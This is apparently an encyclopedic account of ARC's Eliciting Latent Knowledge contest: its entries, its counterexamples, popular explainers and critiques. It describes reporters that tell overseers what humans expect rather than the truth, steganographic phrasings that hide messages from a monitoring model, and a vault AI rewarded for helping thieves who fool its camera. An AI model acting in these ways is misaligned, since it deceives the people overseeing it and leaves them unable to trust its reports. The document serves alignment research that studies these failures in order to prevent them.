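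### Karnofsky's invitation

Karnofsky, the ARC board member whose questions had improved the draft, published *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) on 5 January to urge people to enter. Karnofsky was already working on proposals. The essay describes ELK briefly and is mostly about why people who would never work at ARC should spend serious time on the problem.

Karnofsky's first reason was that research like ARC's was the bottleneck for everything else. Plenty of money and talented people were available to help reduce the risk from AI, but nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was difficult to know what to fund or campaign for. Ordinary experiments might not show how hard it is if they fail to reveal the worst problems. The second reason was Karnofsky's habit of getting "a little too into the weeds" on important topics, in the belief that this improves one's judgment about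 which experts to trust. The essay compares this to charity evaluation, where a site visit doesn't settle whether to recommend the charity but is still very informative. Karnofsky added that people who recruit others into alignment research ought to have some idea of what the work is like.

ELK seemed a good place to start because the field was young and there was little literature to read. Entrants also had to make only one move in the game and could copy examples of earlier moves, and ARC had promised to answer naive questions.

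Karnofsky warned that most players would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, that many would lack the background to follow at all, and that just about everyone would find the contest difficult and possibly frustrating. The essay calls the report extremely dense and says that nobody had optimized or tested it for clarity. That seems too harsh, given Cotra's work on readability and Karnofsky's own questions about the draft, but it is still a fair warning to newcomers about how the report reads.

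In the essay, Karnofsky is also more open about the contest's purpose than ARC was in the rules. He says it existed mostly to find potential hires for ARC, whose research staff then consisted of Christiano and Xu. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. In the rules, ARC stressed helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and did not mention hiring. The two aims fit together easily, as Xu's comment under the essay shows. Xu would consider someone with a technical degree and no alignment background a pretty good fit for the research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, split evenly between reading, resolving confusions and inventing one. For someone who had already thought about alignment a lot, the figure was two to eight hours. Xu added that a person who took longer might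 still be good at the job.

Other readers wanted to know how much work the contest would take. Cotra guessed that someone with a similar background to Cotra's, starting from the finished report, would have an even chance of winning the $5,000 prize after about 20 hours of work. That is an expected $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger prize. Shah had spent perhaps five hours getting to know the report, then one hour coming up with the hypothetical-sensors idea and a counterexample to it.

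Outsiders' comments read quite differently from these insiders' comments. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience came up with two strategies in two hours, assumed this must be due to a misunderstanding, and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Cotra and Xu both said ARC would like to see them. Another reader felt able to contribute to alignment for the first time, then got lost in the vocabulary of the counterexamples and wished for a class over Zoom.

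### The first round

ARC judged the entries that arrived before 14 January as a first round. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, there were 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The listed prizes add up to $70,000, but the list has only seven different names, probably because Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel. Sam Marks received the most, $20,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible as a board member.

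Scott Viteri, whose attempt to state the problem mathematically had prompted Dalrymple's, won $10,000. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple explained that Viteri also had a claim to part of the earlier retroactive prize. Dalrymple estimated that reading Viteri's comment had roughly doubled the chance of having the idea, and had suggested that ARC move 25% of the money to Viteri.

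The figure comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If Viteri joins first, Viteri adds nothing, because Viteri's comment alone does not contain Dalrymple's idea. If Viteri joins second, the chance of the idea rises from half its final value to the whole, so Viteri adds one half. The average of zero and one half is a quarter, or $1,250 of the $5,000. Dalrymple believed that ARC did reallocate the money.

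In the forum thread, people had built on each other's ideas in public. The contest could easily have lost this, because entrants sent their proposals privately to ARC and did not have to publish them. Dalrymple ended the comment by looking forward to publication, so that everyone could build on the ideas in the open.

### One idea and its counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the outcome in *ELK prize results*, which groups the proposals by type and gives a counterexample for each type. One approach shows particularly well how the judging worked, because ARC rewarded its successive versions differently.

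One proposal is based on the fact that a flawless camera hack changes the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. So perhaps training should reward reporters whose answers vary more, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 plans all lead to the same reassuring footage, and ten of them involve a hacked camera. A careful person who saw the footage would put the chance of a hack at 10%. The human simulator answers yes 100 times and earns no reward for variety. The direct translator answers no on the ten hacked plans and earns the reward. But a third reporter can work out the human's 10% and then use the predictor's internal state as a random number generator, answering no about one time in ten. Its answers vary as much as the direct translator's, and they change when the predictor's state changes. But they are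 unrelated to the hacks, so on average it flags only one of the ten hacked plans. On the easy training clips, people are sure of the answer, so this reporter has almost no uncertainty to sample from and still matches the labels.

If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, so is simulating a human and adding a random number. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this type received only an honorable mention.

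A better version rewards answers for being *useful*. Another AI, with limited computing power, has to guess the numbers inside the predictor from the reporter's answers. True statements about the room should help it more than random answers would. The breaker's reply is steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent text. "The diamond is there" and "It's still there" mean the same thing, but a reporter and its partner could agree that the first stands for 0 and the second for 1. Twenty answers with two phrasings each can carry about a million messages. The Alignment Research Center thought channels like this were essentially always available, so it did not count the reply as a new assumption and again gave no more than an honorable mention.

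Some entrants had anticipated this. They restricted the reporter to a small set of possible answers, which removes the freedom of phrasing, and checked its answers against each other so that it could not invent facts wherever the human was unsure. The breaker now needs a reporter that hides its message in its choice among the consistent stories that fit the footage. A crude version would use facts unconnected to anything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and a designer could ban questions about those. The footage also often leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, but that question is harder to ban because it is the one the owner most needs answered.

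ARC admitted that there might be no practical way to hide information like this. It considered the reply "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", so it paid prizes. This was the largest group of winners. It included Shulman, Maxwell, a team of Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Kumar, and Karnofsky, who was named but not paid.

In practice, prizes reflected how much the breaker had to assume, so a broken entry could still win. ARC was not always sure that a winning entry was broken. One winning strategy compresses the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer many questions but another AI can no longer reconstruct the video from it. A human simulator needs to know what the person saw, so the hope is that it would no longer work. ARC replied that the compressor could run the human simulation itself and store only the resulting beliefs, in an efficient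 code. It conceded that the most obvious way of doing this requires listing every possible world, that it was unclear whether any feasible way exists, and that the strategy did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

### The final figures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and about one proposal in six won one. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries and found several tricks and counterexamples that were new to it, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how often different people would arrive at the same idea.

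The closest comparison is the AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for general alignment research. According to LessWrong, it ran from 2017 to 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over four rounds. (The site gives the total payout as $50,000, but its figures for each round add up to $60,000.) The ELK contest drew about twice as many entries in six weeks as those four rounds combined, but it also offered much more money, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from the well-defined game.

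The judges acknowledged that they had made many fuzzy calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and lacked the time to correct mistakes. Some interesting entries won no prize because an old counterexample happened to cover them. ARC warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### What entrants learned

The best record of an ordinary entrant's experience comes from Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had done some machine learning but no technical safety research. West took a week off work in late January to try the contest and described the experience in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. West's solution handled the counterexamples to the regularizers in the report but failed on a very similar one. Looking back, West thought a prediction made before the week would have given about a one-in-three chance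 of getting even that far. Nearly everything West learned that week about what a junior safety researcher does came in the first three days.

After 20 to 30 hours, Karnofsky had no solution worth getting excited about, but he understood the report well enough to nitpick it, which had been the goal. Another entrant spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, while learning some basics of modern machine learning.

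These entrants had learned to attack ideas, including their own, and a summary probably could not have taught this as well. Readers can learn from a summary that a penalty on complexity fails, but an entrant who has spent two days on a penalty and then found a reporter that gets around it will look for a reporter like that next time.

The contest rules contain almost no argument for why ELK matters. ARC wrote in them that the failures it was studying "may or may not come up in practice" and referred readers to the report for the rest. Someone could win $5,000 without reading the appendices on how truthful answers to narrow questions might keep people safe, or thinking about any other part of alignment. Karnofsky supplied some of the missing argument in his essay, where he pointed out that a reliably honest AI could help with many other problems because people could ask it whether they had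 missed anything that would change their minds. That question is considerably broader than "Is the diamond in the room?", and the report offers no guarantee of an answer to it.

Entrants also had no reason to ask how likely a failure was, because one conceivable failure was enough to lose. This made sensible precautions look less useful than they were. When some people proposed adding sensors or making them harder to tamper with, the Alignment Research Center replied that it was generally interested in situations where nobody can prevent tampering. That was a complete answer within the game, but an entrant who had skimmed the report could easily take it to mean that extra cameras are useless, when Christiano and colleagues had called them a sensible thing to buy.

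## Summaries, explainers and newsletter coverage

In April 2022, two months after ARC stopped taking entries for its own contest, EA UC Berkeley, a student group in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), offered students up to $2,500 for a "distillation", a clearer explanation of existing alignment research. The group's announcement, *Calling for Student Submissions*, also required a new example or application. The recommended list of pieces to explain included the ELK report and Wentworth's essay on the pointers problem.

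The organizers hoped to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment, and accessibility was one of their criteria. A commenter on the announcement worried that amateurs might write explanations that seemed good but contained subtle mistakes only someone in the field would notice. An organizer replied that at least one full-time alignment researcher would read the entries. In the end, five people who worked in alignment judged them, two to an entry. The organizers divided each score by that judge's average, so 50 points from a judge who averaged 40 counted as 1.25. The announcement had listed rigor among the criteria, but the final rubric had no separate line for it.

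The Berkeley contest received 48 entries from 26 universities, and the two largest prizes went to distillations of other research. At least three retellings of ELK came out of the contest, all posted on LessWrong. The posts use slightly different names for the contest, but all appear to refer to this one.

### Hobbhahn's summary

Marius Hobbhahn's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)* (2022) is the longest of the three, at about 5,000 words. Hobbhahn published it on 8 June, after the deadline, and explained that it had turned into more of a summary than a distillation. He thought the main idea behind ELK takes less than two minutes to explain, so a longer text is mostly useful for the individual strategies and how they relate to one another. He also thought that a 50-page report scares some people off, and that they could get most of the understanding from something less than a fifth as long.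 (Fifty pages is roughly the report without its appendices.)

Hobbhahn keeps the report's order, terms and figures. He adds an introduction on Christiano, who led the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC and is known for proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Hobbhahn has the impression, which he describes as a very limited outside view, that Christiano kept running into the same obstacle because each technique eventually depends on knowing what the model "truly thinks". In debate, for example, one must be able to trust the debaters.

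He also compares ELK with interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Interpretability researchers often look at single neurons or small circuits, which gets complicated in a model with billions of parameters. A solution to ELK would let people ask the model questions in plain language and get honest answers, as though the model had taken a truth serum.

Hobbhahn's examples are partly his own. One is an assistant, built on a future language model, that helps officials design a state's education policy. It might recommend a policy only because it predicts that the officials will like it. Another is a political leader whose advisers have learned to say what the leader wants to hear. This analogy, which Hobbhahn calls imperfect but helpful, likens the human simulator to a yes-man.

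Hobbhahn says what he leaves out. He omits the Bayes nets from his account of the baseline strategy because he doesn't think readers strictly need them, though he calls them helpful and refers readers to the report for them. He omits learned optimizers for the same reason, as well as the details of one regularizer and the contest entries that earned only honorable mentions.

Most of Hobbhahn's text is about the strategies. It covers three ways of getting better training data and five regularizers, each with the breaker's reply. One regularizer penalizes computation time. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the direct translator should only have to look up the answer, while the human simulator has to run through a person's whole chain of reasoning. The breaker replies that looking up the answer could in some cases be as hard as deciphering an encrypted message, and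 then the simulator is faster.

Another regularizer penalizes reporters that rely on "downstream" variables, the ones that the predictor computes late. It is meant to penalize the human simulator, which depends on what the video shows, because the predictor computes the video last. But suppose that a robber tampers with the camera first and comes back later for the diamond. The simulator can then predict what a person will see and believe from variables at the time of the tampering, while the translator needs variables from the time of the theft. The penalty therefore falls on the translator, the reporter that the regularizer was meant to favor.

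A third idea is to compare answers across nearly identical scenes. If tampering is obvious in one scene and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions it only in the obvious one is probably simulating a human. The breaker looks for a bad reporter that has learned to be consistent, but ARC wasn't sure that this reporter would need as little computation as the honest one, so Hobbhahn calls the counterexample tentative.

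The part that gave him trouble was imitative generalization, a way of teaching people what a model has learned without waiting for human or AI scientists to work it out. In the report, the training process searches for a better Bayes net *for the human to use*, scoring each candidate by how plausible people find it in advance and how well they would predict the videos if they adopted it.

Some invented scores show how this works and how it fails. If people keep their present picture of the world, they might score 0 for plausibility and −40 for prediction, for a total of −40. Adding the idea that strong magnets distort the camera image might lower plausibility to −5 but improve prediction to −12, for a total of −17, so people should adopt it. A net made of concepts that no human has ever used might score −30 and −2, for a total of −32, which is worse than the total with magnets. With ten times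 as many videos, though, the prediction scores grow tenfold, and the net's total of −50 is better than the −125 with magnets. People would then have an excellent predictor with no variable for a diamond or a robber. Because of this mismatch, Hobbhahn, following the report, turns next to ontology identification.

In a note on this strategy, Hobbhahn writes that he is not confident he has understood it and will update the text if he is wrong. One reader found the summary useful but could not follow this explanation until they had read another post on imitative generalization. The reader wanted to know what kind of changes the method considers, which model it changes, and how anyone evaluates whether a change helps a human predict better. The model is the human's Bayes net, which Hobbhahn had left out earlier in the summary as unnecessary. He thanked the reader and promised to make the passage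 clearer.

The last part covers the prizewinning proposals from ARC's contest, in seven groups. In one group, the designers train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors. The first predictor is so simple that simulating a human would be harder than translating, so its reporter should be honest. Each later reporter is allowed to differ only slightly from the one before. The breaker replies that a small gain in ability can come with a large change in how the predictor represents the world, for instance from objects to atoms, and the reporters may switch to simulating a human at that step.

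Another group builds a copy of human reasoning into the predictor as a subroutine and rewards the predictor for making use of it. The hope is that the predictor will have to translate its knowledge into human terms to use the subroutine, but it might instead use the subroutine for an unrelated calculation.

### Croesus, Cerberus and the magpies

Another entrant turned the report into a fable. The author, who had never written about AI safety before, wanted to convey the ideas faithfully and without jargon to readers who know nothing about machine learning. The fable is more than 3,000 words long, has pictures, and ends with a glossary for people who go on to read the report.

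King Croesus hides his gold in a cave on an island that nobody else knows about. There are no thieves, but the island is full of magpies. He hires mercenaries to guard the gold, then a reporter to watch the mercenaries. When he realizes that the reporter knows what he would like to hear, he turns to Cerberus, a three-headed dog who will do almost anything for the king's cookies but shares no language with him.

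Cerberus sits in a control room and works the cave's traps and pistons with levers. One head, Delphy, gets an overhead map of the cave and a proposed action, and has to draw the map that will result. Another, Hasky, answers the king's questions about what is going on in the cave. The third, Ely, predicts how pleased the king would be and chooses the action. In the glossary, Delphy is the predictor, Hasky is the reporter, Ely is the part of the system that judges outcomes, and the cookies are gradient descent.

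The author explains latent knowledge with two maps. The first shows a large magpie and a small one in the cave. The second is Delphy's prediction of the cave after a certain action, with a door closed on the large bird and one coin missing from the other side. This map doesn't show a theft, but Delphy could hardly have left out the right coin without working out that the small bird would take it.

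To train Hasky, Croesus runs the cave himself for several exhausting days, writes down questions about what happened and answers them from his own knowledge. Hasky earns a cookie whenever his answer matches the king's. Hasky and the other heads eventually answer every question correctly.

Then Cerberus moves the pistons in a long sequence that the king has never tried, and a magpie disappears from the map with no gold missing. Croesus asks where it went, and Hasky answers that the pistons pushed it outside. The king can't tell which of two versions of the story he is in. Hasky's answer is true in one, but in the other the bird is buried under the gold, where a view from above can't show it, and Hasky has given the answer that Croesus would have guessed.

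The author's most useful addition is an analogy to a jar of colored balls. Each ball represents a Hasky that training might produce, green if he is honest and red if he would mislead the king in even one situation. Training is like drawing a ball blindfolded. New training data changes what is in the jar, while a regularizer restricts the draw to one part of it. Nobody knows how many balls are red, and Croesus wants none of them to be.

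Croesus's friend Lydia plays the breaker, and her job in each round is to find a red ball. Croesus first suggests consulting experts and libraries so that he can follow what Cerberus does. Lydia imagines a chemical reaction, beyond any human chemist, that turns the gold into worthless foam that looks the same. He then proposes to walk through the cave and check Hasky's answers in person. She describes pistons that shave half a millimeter off every ingot, a loss too small for him to measure, and press the shavings into a coin for a magpie. The author traces this round to Maxwell's proposal about extra sensors and Christiano's published counterexamples, not to the report.

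Finally, Croesus offers fewer cookies for slow answers. Lydia supposes that Cerberus thinks in smells. To say whether the gold is real, Hasky would have to translate hundreds of mixed smells into human ideas, and it may be quicker to keep a small model of Croesus and consult that instead.

The story ends with Croesus back at work and asks the reader for suggestions. In a closing note, the author lists two problems that would remain even if Hasky were honest: turning honest answers into a good measure of what people want, and getting the AI to adopt that measure as its goal.

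### ScienceAI and the cancer drug

The shortest of the three, submitted in May 2022 and well under 2,000 words long, leaves out the vault, diamond and camera. It begins with ScienceAI, an imaginary system that is very good at writing research papers. Someone asks it for a cure for cancer, and it produces a recipe for a drug that everyone should take. Even the experts can't tell what the recipe would do. It would help to get a truthful answer from ScienceAI about whether the drug would kill the person who takes it, or whether a step in the recipe would kill everyone on Earth.

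The author compares an AI to a factory that takes in requests and produces ideas, with other ideas as intermediate steps. A tiny factory might estimate someone's risk of obesity from their weight, height and hours of exercise, computing their body mass index along the way. The author is willing to say that the factory "knows" this person has a high index, because that idea is among the causes of the final estimate. Christiano and colleagues offer something similar only as an informal sign of knowledge. In a real network, the intermediate ideas have no labels and may fill gigabytes for a single request, so nobody can find out what the network knows by reading through them all.

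The obvious remedy is to train the AI on questions with known answers, such as what happens if you swallow a teaspoon of arsenic. The hope is that training will connect the AI's existing ideas to a plain-language output. The author thinks this might work for systems less capable than people but describes two ways it could fail for stronger ones. In the first, training builds a small, separate question-answering part that isn't connected to the rest of the system. Designers might be able to spot and penalize this.

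The other failure is harder to see. ScienceAI probably already has a part that predicts what people would say, since it writes like them and forecasts the results of psychology experiments. Training could teach it to answer every question with that part. It would then answer the arsenic question correctly, but if asked about the new drug, it would say what a person would think after reading the recipe.

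The explainer ends with reasons for working on ELK. The author saw it as a bridge between mathematical theories of ideal agents and practical work on present-day systems, and as simpler than alignment as a whole because it concerns facts rather than values. They also thought that progress on ELK was much faster than on alignment generally, and that someone might solve it within a few years.

### Reference entries

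AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that specialists and volunteers run for newcomers, has an entry called *What is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?* It is a few paragraphs long, and most of it is a quotation from the opening of the report, which describes plans that tamper with cameras "so they show happy humans regardless of what's really happening". The editors had drafted a paraphrase of the camera story but published the quotation instead.

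The site's writers themselves contributed a one-sentence definition, the hope that a solution would make it easier to tell whether an AI is safe, and a description of ARC's method as a form of red teaming, which means attacking one's own proposals to find their weak points. For more, they refer readers to the report and to Hobbhahn's summary. In a companion entry, *How is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?*, they use their own words. They introduce the predictor as an AI agent that forecasts the state of the world and then acts, and the reporter as another model that tells you what the predictor believes. They say the problem is difficult because people sometimes label things wrongly, so a reporter gets more approval for modeling what people believe than for telling the truth.

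LessWrong's wiki entry on ELK, last edited in January 2025, repeats the same opening passage by Christiano and colleagues. Anyone who looks up the term on either site therefore reads the authors' own description of the problem, which mentions happy humans but not a diamond.

The Prometheus Science Bowl's *What is ELK?* is a longer explainer for people who might want to propose solutions. It is undated, but it mentions Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that could do hundreds of different tasks, as a recent example. It retells the SmartVault story with the predictor, the reporter and the single camera. Unlike the other explainers, it also discusses the complaint that ELK is too far removed from anything that could really happen.

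They answer with more ordinary cases. If someone asks Gato for a paper on a controversial subject, it would be good to know which sources it used and whether they were dangerous. A more capable system meant to maximize a company's efficiency might conclude that the best way is to kill its human operators, and the owners would see only a 20% improvement in efficiency. The writers recommend ARC's report to anyone who wants more technical definitions.

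### The newsletter that promised a summary

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a roundup of new alignment research, would be a natural place to look for a short, expert account. Shah usually summarizes a paper and then adds a signed opinion, so readers can tell the paper's claims from his own views. In 2020 he had led an issue with "inaccessible information", an earlier essay by Christiano about much the same difficulty. He also knew the report well, having come up with the hypothetical-sensors proposal.

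Shah mentioned the contest in *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), which came out as a podcast on 23 January. The highlights of that issue were two debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky and less pessimistic researchers, and the ELK prizes were among the news items. Shah described ARC's report and the prizes in three sentences and gave the end of January as the deadline. (The rules give 15 February, perhaps after an extension.) He recommended the contest as a good way to test one's fit for theoretical alignment research, since he thought even someone with little background could plausibly get up to speed in tens of hours. He didn't explain what latent knowledge was, but wrote that he would "try to summarize ELK next week, but no promises".

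The next issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), came out on 5 July, more than five months later. Shah apologized for the gap, saying he had been really busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. In the meantime, ARC had closed its contest and announced the winners, and the Berkeley students had written their distillations. Shah covered none of this and listed only announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed, most of them job advertisements. ARC appears once, in an advertisement for Redwood Research, because the two organizations shared an office space.

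Later that month, Shah returned to proper summaries in *Alignment Newsletter #173* (2022), which focused on DeepMind's language models and did not cover ELK. There has been no issue since, so the newsletter never summarized the report.

### Scott Alexander's essay

On 25 July, four days after that last issue, Scott Alexander introduced ELK to a general audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay of about 4,000 words in his Machine Alignment Monday series. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog on medicine, science and politics. The Berkeley organizers had named him as an example of a good distiller, and he had advertised their contest.

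The diamond does not appear until more than a quarter of the way through. Alexander begins with a researcher he had met whose job was to align GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He laughed at first, because the job sounded to him like being a firefighter who specializes in birthday candles, but the researcher had a real puzzle. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the advanced model would call the bad luck a superstition if asked directly, so it is hard to blame the mistake on ignorance. His explanation is that the model was never trying to tell the truth. It predicts how a text will continue, and texts about broken mirrors often continue with bad luck.

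Asking the model to tell the truth may help, but Alexander considers this a hack. People mostly demand the truth when they expect lies, as judges do with witnesses, so the request could even make false answers more likely. He then considers training. Suppose you mark the bad-luck answer wrong and mark right an answer that says nothing happens and that anyone who disagrees is superstitious, then do the same for stepping on cracks. The model may now give the approved answer to everything, including what happens if you stick a fork in an electrical socket. If you add the socket to the examples, the model may instead learn to give whatever answer would get the most votes on a question-and-answer site. However many examples you add, rules other than "tell the truth" will still fit them.

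The worst of those rules is "say what the questioner thinks is true", which the report calls the human simulator. Even with perfect labels, the AI might learn this rule instead of telling the truth, because both fit the training data equally well, and a single wrong label favors the simulator. Alexander therefore asks his readers whether they are feeling lucky. By this point he has explained the report's main argument without mentioning a reporter or a vault.

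He next explains why anyone would expect an AI to report its own misbehavior. His example is a robot that seems to have learned to put strawberries in a bucket. It may instead have learned to throw red things at shiny ones, and could later tear off somebody's large red nose and throw it at a streetlight. Asking such a robot about its plans seems pointless, but a neural network can have several heads that share one body. A chess program can have one head rewarded when black wins and another rewarded when white wins, both drawing on the same knowledge of chess. One could likewise attach a truth-telling head to the strawberry picker, with access to everything the picker has learned. The remaining difficulty is how to train that head, and here the mirror problem returns.

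He describes the vault only after this. In Alexander's version, a superintelligent AI guards the diamond and trains against simulated thieves. It improves until it uses traps its designers never built, and a thief who reaches the diamond vanishes. The designers can no longer follow its reasoning, so they look at the camera feed and press a lever to reward or punish it. Then a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. The designers see a diamond and reward the AI, so training pushes it toward helping thieves who use photographs.

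Alexander argues that the AI could easily have stopped the thief and was not outwitted. The AI was always a machine for getting reward, and it gets more by cooperating with the thief than by stopping him. It might also discover the same trick by itself while trying random actions.

He raises the practical fixes readers will think of, such as giving the raters a 3D model of the whole room or hiring a good security expert to protect the camera. He calls these "too boring to be worth the ARC team's time", because the vault stands for every situation in which people can't be sure of their information. He asks readers to imagine living in "Security Hell".

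He covers the Bayes nets briefly and admits he doesn't know much about them. He gathers from the picture that they consist of little circles connected by lines. In his account, the AI has one such net and humans have another, and the new head has to translate between them. He then defines the direct translator and the human simulator and quotes the report's explanation of why training can't separate them.

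Alexander counts about a dozen strategies in the report and picks three as a representative sample, with page numbers. In the first, the operator labels her own tricks. Alexander gives ARC's objection that a reporter could stay honest only about tricks a human would think of.

The next proposal is a penalty on complexity, which he expects some readers have been impatient for. An AI that seems to have learned not to kill people could have learned to spare everyone except those with purple hair, if no such people appear in its training data. In practice nobody expects this, because the simpler rule fits the data just as well. Similarly, translating a few of the vault AI's terms ought to be simpler than reproducing a person's whole train of thought.

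To use invented figures, a translator might take 200 lines of code and a simulator 1,000, so the penalty would favor the translator. But if the AI thinks in terms of single atoms, finding "the diamond" in its memory could take 5,000 lines, and the penalty would favor the simulator. Alexander quotes the authors acknowledging that the atom example isn't very realistic, but also saying that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

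He has a good analogy for the last of the three. Suppose you suspect that your Chinese translator is making things up. You could hand over a recording in Japanese or Klingon without saying so. An honest translator will be lost, while a fraud will produce a fluent translation as usual. ARC's counterpart is to penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors, using a term such as the logarithm of their number. A human simulator that gave sensible answers with 1,000 predictors would get a penalty of about 6.9, and a direct translator that worked with only one would get none. The breaker responds with a simulator that memorizes what its own predictor looks like and outputs gibberish with any other. It also works with only one predictor, so it gets no penalty either.

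Alexander says many of ARC's objections will strike readers as speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and that the authors admit this. He explains that they want to prepare for superintelligent systems, whose slightest failure could be fatal, and he quotes their case for optimism. He gives the contest's final figures and describes one winning proposal, which compresses the predictor's state until a human simulator can no longer use it.

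The essay ends with two specialists' views. The first is a quotation of more than 500 words from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks that ELK leaves most of the alignment problem untouched. The second is Mark Xu's April 2022 update. After about nine months of work, Xu felt that ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found any core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps a third, and expected ARC to keep going until something showed that its basic intuitions were wrong. Alexander told interested readers that they had missed the contest, and suggested that they post their ideas on the Alignment Forum or apply for a job at ARC.

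## Critical posts and the replies to them

The Nate Soares criticism that Alexander quoted at length comes from a July 2022 post arguing that most current alignment plans miss what Soares considers the hard part. Alexander's essay probably made it the most widely read objection to ELK, and Christiano answered it in detail. Other critics got a short comment or no answer, so the best available reply to some of them is in the report.

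### Abilities that gradient descent did not produce

Soares expects what he calls a sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training but whatever had kept it well behaved does not. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented birth control.

The post's section on ELK is an imagined conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the plan. In this version, developers train a reporter alongside a growing AI. The reporter gives a warning when the AI starts to contemplate deception, and a third system uses the warning to bring out the bad behavior so that gradient descent can remove it. The plan assumes that gradient descent can decode whatever it can create.

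Soares doubts this. The AI's newest abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge accumulated in its culture rather than its genes. Gradient updates might then fail to remove the bad behavior, or at least fail to remove it quickly. The AI's concepts might also become unreadable. Soares imagines scientists scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up well as far as the primates, but then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scanners are little help in following a thought about topology. If the reporter does keep up with the AI, it must be a very capable system itself, and someone has to keep it honest through the same jump in capabilities.

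Christiano agreed that abilities can come from elsewhere. An AI might run its own search for policies that work. Patterns of thought that tend to gain influence might spread inside it without being chosen. The AI might also work out better ways to think, or deploy new algorithms with risks of their own. He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. Aligning a search inside the model looked to him much like aligning gradient descent outside it, except that designers can't reach the inner search directly. They would have to make training favor an aligned search, and show that training can find one about as easily as an unaligned one. This was partly why ARC doubted that a simple regularizer would solve ELK. ARC hoped that an AI that was aligned so far would try to stay aligned as it redesigned its own thinking, and would treat new dangers as problems to solve.

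On unreadable concepts, Christiano explained that ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how training can find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. Over a run of a million steps, the reporter would then face a million small updates instead of one large one. This describes the task but doesn't show how to do it. ARC had rejected contest entries that train a series of reporters, because a small gain in ability can bring a large change in how the predictor represents the world. A gradient step is much smaller than the gaps in those entries, but Christiano did not show that it is small enough to avoid this problem.

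His main complaint was that Soares's argument was too vague to work on. He wanted an example of a computation the AI might be running, so that one could ask why it stays accurate in new situations and whether the reporter would too. When he tried this himself, he saw no big obstacles. He conceded that it wouldn't be crazy for Soares to find ARC's hopes for ELK equally vague.

John Wentworth, the researcher behind the pointers problem, disagreed. Wentworth's reading, which he admitted was uncharitable, was that Christiano assumed finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part. Wentworth argued that researchers who keep running into similar obstacles should take the pattern seriously even before they can formalize it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty and say which approaches it breaks, not formalizing it. He said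 ARC had plenty of approaches that failed for reasons it could describe, but none that survived all of those and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

Christiano seems right about how to do research, since it is hard to make progress on a difficulty without examples. But the lack of examples doesn't make the difficulty unlikely, and a worst-case standard is less reassuring if the breaker can only use cases that somebody has described.

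In September, Soares published notes on his discussions with Greenblatt. They included a claim he hoped everyone could accept, that Christiano's family of plans would offer little hope if enough of several conditions held. One condition was that early powerful AIs would gain significant abilities by methods other than gradient descent. Greenblatt tentatively agreed. Christiano agreed only that the specific plan in the notes would then be much less likely to work, and he still thought working on its parts was a good bet.

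A commenter on those notes raised a different problem. If developers train an AI until nothing inside it knows that it is deceiving them, they may get one that deceives them without knowing it. Christiano answered with the hope, described in the report, of keeping people safe while they work out what they want. He didn't find his own answer very persuasive, but thought this step was fairly unlikely to be the weakest part of the plan.

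### Why believe the reporter?

An anonymous forum member had published a much shorter attack on 1 May 2022. It likened the report to yak shaving (doing an endless series of small chores before the real job) and called it a "philosophical rabbit hole of caveats". The post reduces one of the report's paragraphs to the claim that if you ask an AI whether it is telling the truth and it says no, you know that it is lying. The writer asked how trusting that answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you at all, and argued that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes.

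The only commenter on the post defended the report's scope but didn't answer the question about trust. The commenter said that the causal diagrams were there only for concreteness, that much of the report's length came from explaining why naive strategies fail, and that ELK put an upper bound on what interpretability could achieve in theory.

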